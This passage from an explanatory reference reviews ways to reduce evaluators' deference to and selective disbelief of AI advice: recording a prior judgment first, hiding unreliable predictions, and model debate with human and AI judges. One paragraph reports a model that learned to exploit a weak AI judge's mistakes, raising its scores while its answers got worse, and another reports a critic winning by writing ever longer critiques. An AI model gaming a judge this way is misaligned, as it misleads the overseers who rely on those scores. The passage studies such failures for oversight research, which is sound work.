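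An evaluator could look at the question and data before reading an AI's answer. This should limit deference to the AI, because the evaluator has to form a view without its help. But it takes longer, and someone has to control what the evaluator sees. It is also hard to use with a short chatbot answer, which may have no separate method to examine.

Recording a judgment first can also make people more resistant to correct advice, as in the face-matching experiment. A firm first judgment could protect evaluators from a persuasive AI if it is right, but make them harder to correct if it is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI arguments for true and false answers were equally persuasive to people with little confidence in their own answer. Arguments for a falsehood were relatively less successful with people who were already confident of the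 truth. But 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

Recording a probability may work better than recording a verdict, because an evaluator can move from 70% to 55% without declaring the first answer wrong. None of these experiments compared the two.

### Withholding advice that may be wrong

A developer can also try to prevent harm by hiding an AI's least reliable advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 American clinicians who treated written cases of acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, or none of them.

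The clinicians first treated three patients without AI, then six more with it. One group saw all of the AI's predictions. For the other group, the system hid some of them and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". The researchers used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, plus enough correct ones to make up about 11% of those hidden. In practice, a system would have to guess which predictions were unreliable.

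The table shows how clinicians did on the conditions for which the AI's prediction was wrong or selected for hiding.

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI had deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions recovered some of the lost accuracy and brought unneeded treatments back to about the original level. But clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they had without AI. Some may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it was not one. They may also have paid more attention to the conditions with visible predictions.

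Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work, but by 2 points among those who had. Practice might help. However, the experienced group also differed in age and training, and the study was too small to test the difference properly.

This procedure mainly targets automation bias. It doesn't help clinicians who reject correct advice, and how much harm it does depends on which error is worse. Jabbour and colleagues note that, in these patients, missing a treatment may be more dangerous than giving an unnecessary one.

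### Debate between models

In a debate, the evaluator hears two AI models argue for opposite answers, each trying to expose faults in the other's case, and then decides which model is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The proposal depends on convincing lies being harder to tell than to refute.

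Debate is appealing as a remedy for selective disbelief because the judge does not have to think of all the objections. The opposing side points out faults that the judge would not look for in a welcome answer, and the defending side replies to the obvious objections to an answer the judge would dismiss as unwelcome.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) reported the first major success for debate with language models. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that only the two debating models could read. In each of three rounds, the models simultaneously wrote arguments of up to 150 words each. They could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine.

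In Khan and colleagues' experiment, human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% with no help. Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", in which the judge can question a single AI adviser arguing for an assigned answer that is right half the time. Judges in the experiment were right 78% of the time with such an adviser.

Making the models more persuasive helped AI judges in debates but harmed them when there was only one adviser. A lone adviser could make a wrong answer look better with no one to object, while in a debate the added persuasiveness helped the model defending the right answer more than its opponent.

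This experiment provides little evidence about selective disbelief, since the judges had no reason to care what happened in an obscure story. They also did not have the text, so the models could help simply by quoting it.

### Judges who begin with strong or mistaken beliefs

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on a subject that people did care about. Their judges were 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 with skeptical views. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. They gave an answer, went through three rounds with either two opposing models or a single adviser, and answered again.

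Overall accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser. Among mainstream judges, debate raised accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1%, while the adviser lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9%. Skeptical judges improved with both, from 62.0% to 69.0% with debate and from 59.3% to 64.3% with the adviser, and their final scores did not differ significantly between the two.

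The two groups started with similar accuracy, so a judge's general outlook poorly predicted whether they were right about a particular claim. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tied general beliefs more closely to specific answers. They chose ten scientific developments unfamiliar to most people and asked about each development in general before asking a specific question. For example, someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed is likely to get a question about their regulation wrong.

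Ninety-two people each judged one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Among those who began with the correct general belief, accuracy on the specific question rose from 62% to 70%. Among those who began with the wrong one, it rose from 20% to 44%. With a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy fell from 60% to 58% among judges who began with the correct belief and from 38% to 34% among those who began with the wrong one. The overall gain from debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%, was statistically significant, but neither group's gain was significant on its own.

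Debate helped the mistaken judges, but they were still wrong more often than right. The judges' accuracy started below 50%, so it would have risen even if the debate had just confused them into guessing at random. How they changed their minds counts against that explanation. The table, calculated from the percentages in both studies, shows how often judges corrected a wrong answer or abandoned a right one.

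| Judges and procedure | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream judges, debate | 43% | 13% |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream judges, single adviser | 42% | 36% |
| Carro and colleagues, all judges, debate | 35% | 11% |
| Carro and colleagues, all judges, single adviser | 41% | 44% |

Debate corrected about as many wrong answers as a single adviser did, or slightly fewer. Its advantage was that it helped judges keep answers that were already right. Debate is therefore better supported as a way to stop judges from accepting persuasive falsehoods than as a way to stop them from rejecting unwelcome truths. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges who were wrong and more than 70% confident corrected themselves in only a third of debates, while 42% of such judges did so with a single adviser, although this difference was not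 significant.

A single adviser that is wrong half the time is also a harsh comparison. When Rahman and colleagues' adviser argued for the truth, judges ended up right about 84% of the time, and when it argued for a falsehood, about 37%. If *q* is the share of cases in which the adviser is right, the judges' expected accuracy is roughly:

$$0.84q+0.37(1-q)$$

When *q* is above about 0.70, this exceeds the 70.1% that judges reached with debate. The calculation assumes that judges would respond to each argument the same way if the adviser were more reliable, but it suggests that people checking a mostly accurate and honest model might do better with its advice alone than with debate. Debate is more useful when the model may be trying to mislead them, or when nobody knows how often it is right.

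Combining several judges may help further. When Carro and colleagues grouped people in threes after the experiment and gave more weight to confident votes, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate in a chat room brought no further gain.

### Debate with AI judges

An AI judge would make debate cheaper, but the results are mixed. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a change just short of statistical significance. When the researchers instructed Claude to hold a false general belief, debate lowered its accuracy on the specific questions from 13% to 8%. This drop resembles selective disbelief, but Claude may have been following the instruction.

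*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* identifies when a critic is likely to help an AI judge. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, and another agreed or disagreed with it. This improved the judge's verdicts in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they did not reject many more correct ones. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, so further rounds may not be worthwhile.

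Debate can also make an AI judge harder to exploit while a model learns from its verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using a weaker AI as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its scores rose while its answers got worse. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training with a perfect answer checker reached 77.3%.

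In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues found that limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also kept the critic from explaining complicated faults.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that models work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify. This could suit a data analysis, where two models might agree on everything except whether the agent should have adjusted for one variable.

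Developers may not be using any of these procedures yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

### A procedure for one surprising report

The policy adviser from the start of this reference could combine several of these procedures. The adviser thinks there is a 20% chance that immigration raises support for welfare, and an AI agent has just produced a report that supports this claim.

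| Step | Tested on people using AI? |
|---|---|
| 1. Before opening the report, the adviser writes down the 20% estimate. | Yes, with mixed results: a recorded first answer may harden resistance |
| 2. A colleague hides the result and its source but discloses how many analyses lay behind it. The adviser grades the methods and lists their faults. | No: borrowed from journals and forensic laboratories |
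| 3. The adviser sees the result and adds a methodological objection only if it would count equally against the opposite result. | No: borrowed from psychology |
| 4. Two models argue for and against the conclusion in short rounds, and the adviser checks their main claims. | Yes: debate improved human accuracy in several experiments |
| 5. The adviser updates the original estimate once, using the strength of the evidence. | No: it follows from Bayes' rule |

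Suppose a sound report of this kind would have a likelihood ratio of 3. In step 2, the adviser finds that the agent left out several countries without a good reason and lowers the ratio to 2. After seeing the result, the adviser also wants to object to the survey's wording, but admits that the same wording would have seemed fine in a report with the opposite result. In step 4, the model arguing against the report says that the agent miscoded a variable. The adviser checks the code and finds no such mistake.

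The ratio therefore stays at 2, which turns the adviser's original odds of 1 to 4 into 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. Lowering the ratio again because the conclusion is surprising would count the prior twice. Once the agent restores the missing countries and reruns the analysis, the adviser can also approve the report while still thinking that its conclusion is probably false.

No experiment has tested the whole sequence, and the sequence would be slow to carry out. Each session in Rahman and colleagues' study took about 11 minutes, so debates alone would take about 183 hours for 1,000 outputs. Debating only the 300 outputs that the evaluator in the earlier example disagreed with would take 55 hours, but would bring back the uneven checking that the procedure is meant to prevent. Adding a random 100 of the 700 outputs the evaluator agreed with would take another 18 hours. About ten of those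 100 would contain errors at first. If that number rose as training continued, the developer would have a warning that errors were shifting to the kind of output the evaluator seldom checked.
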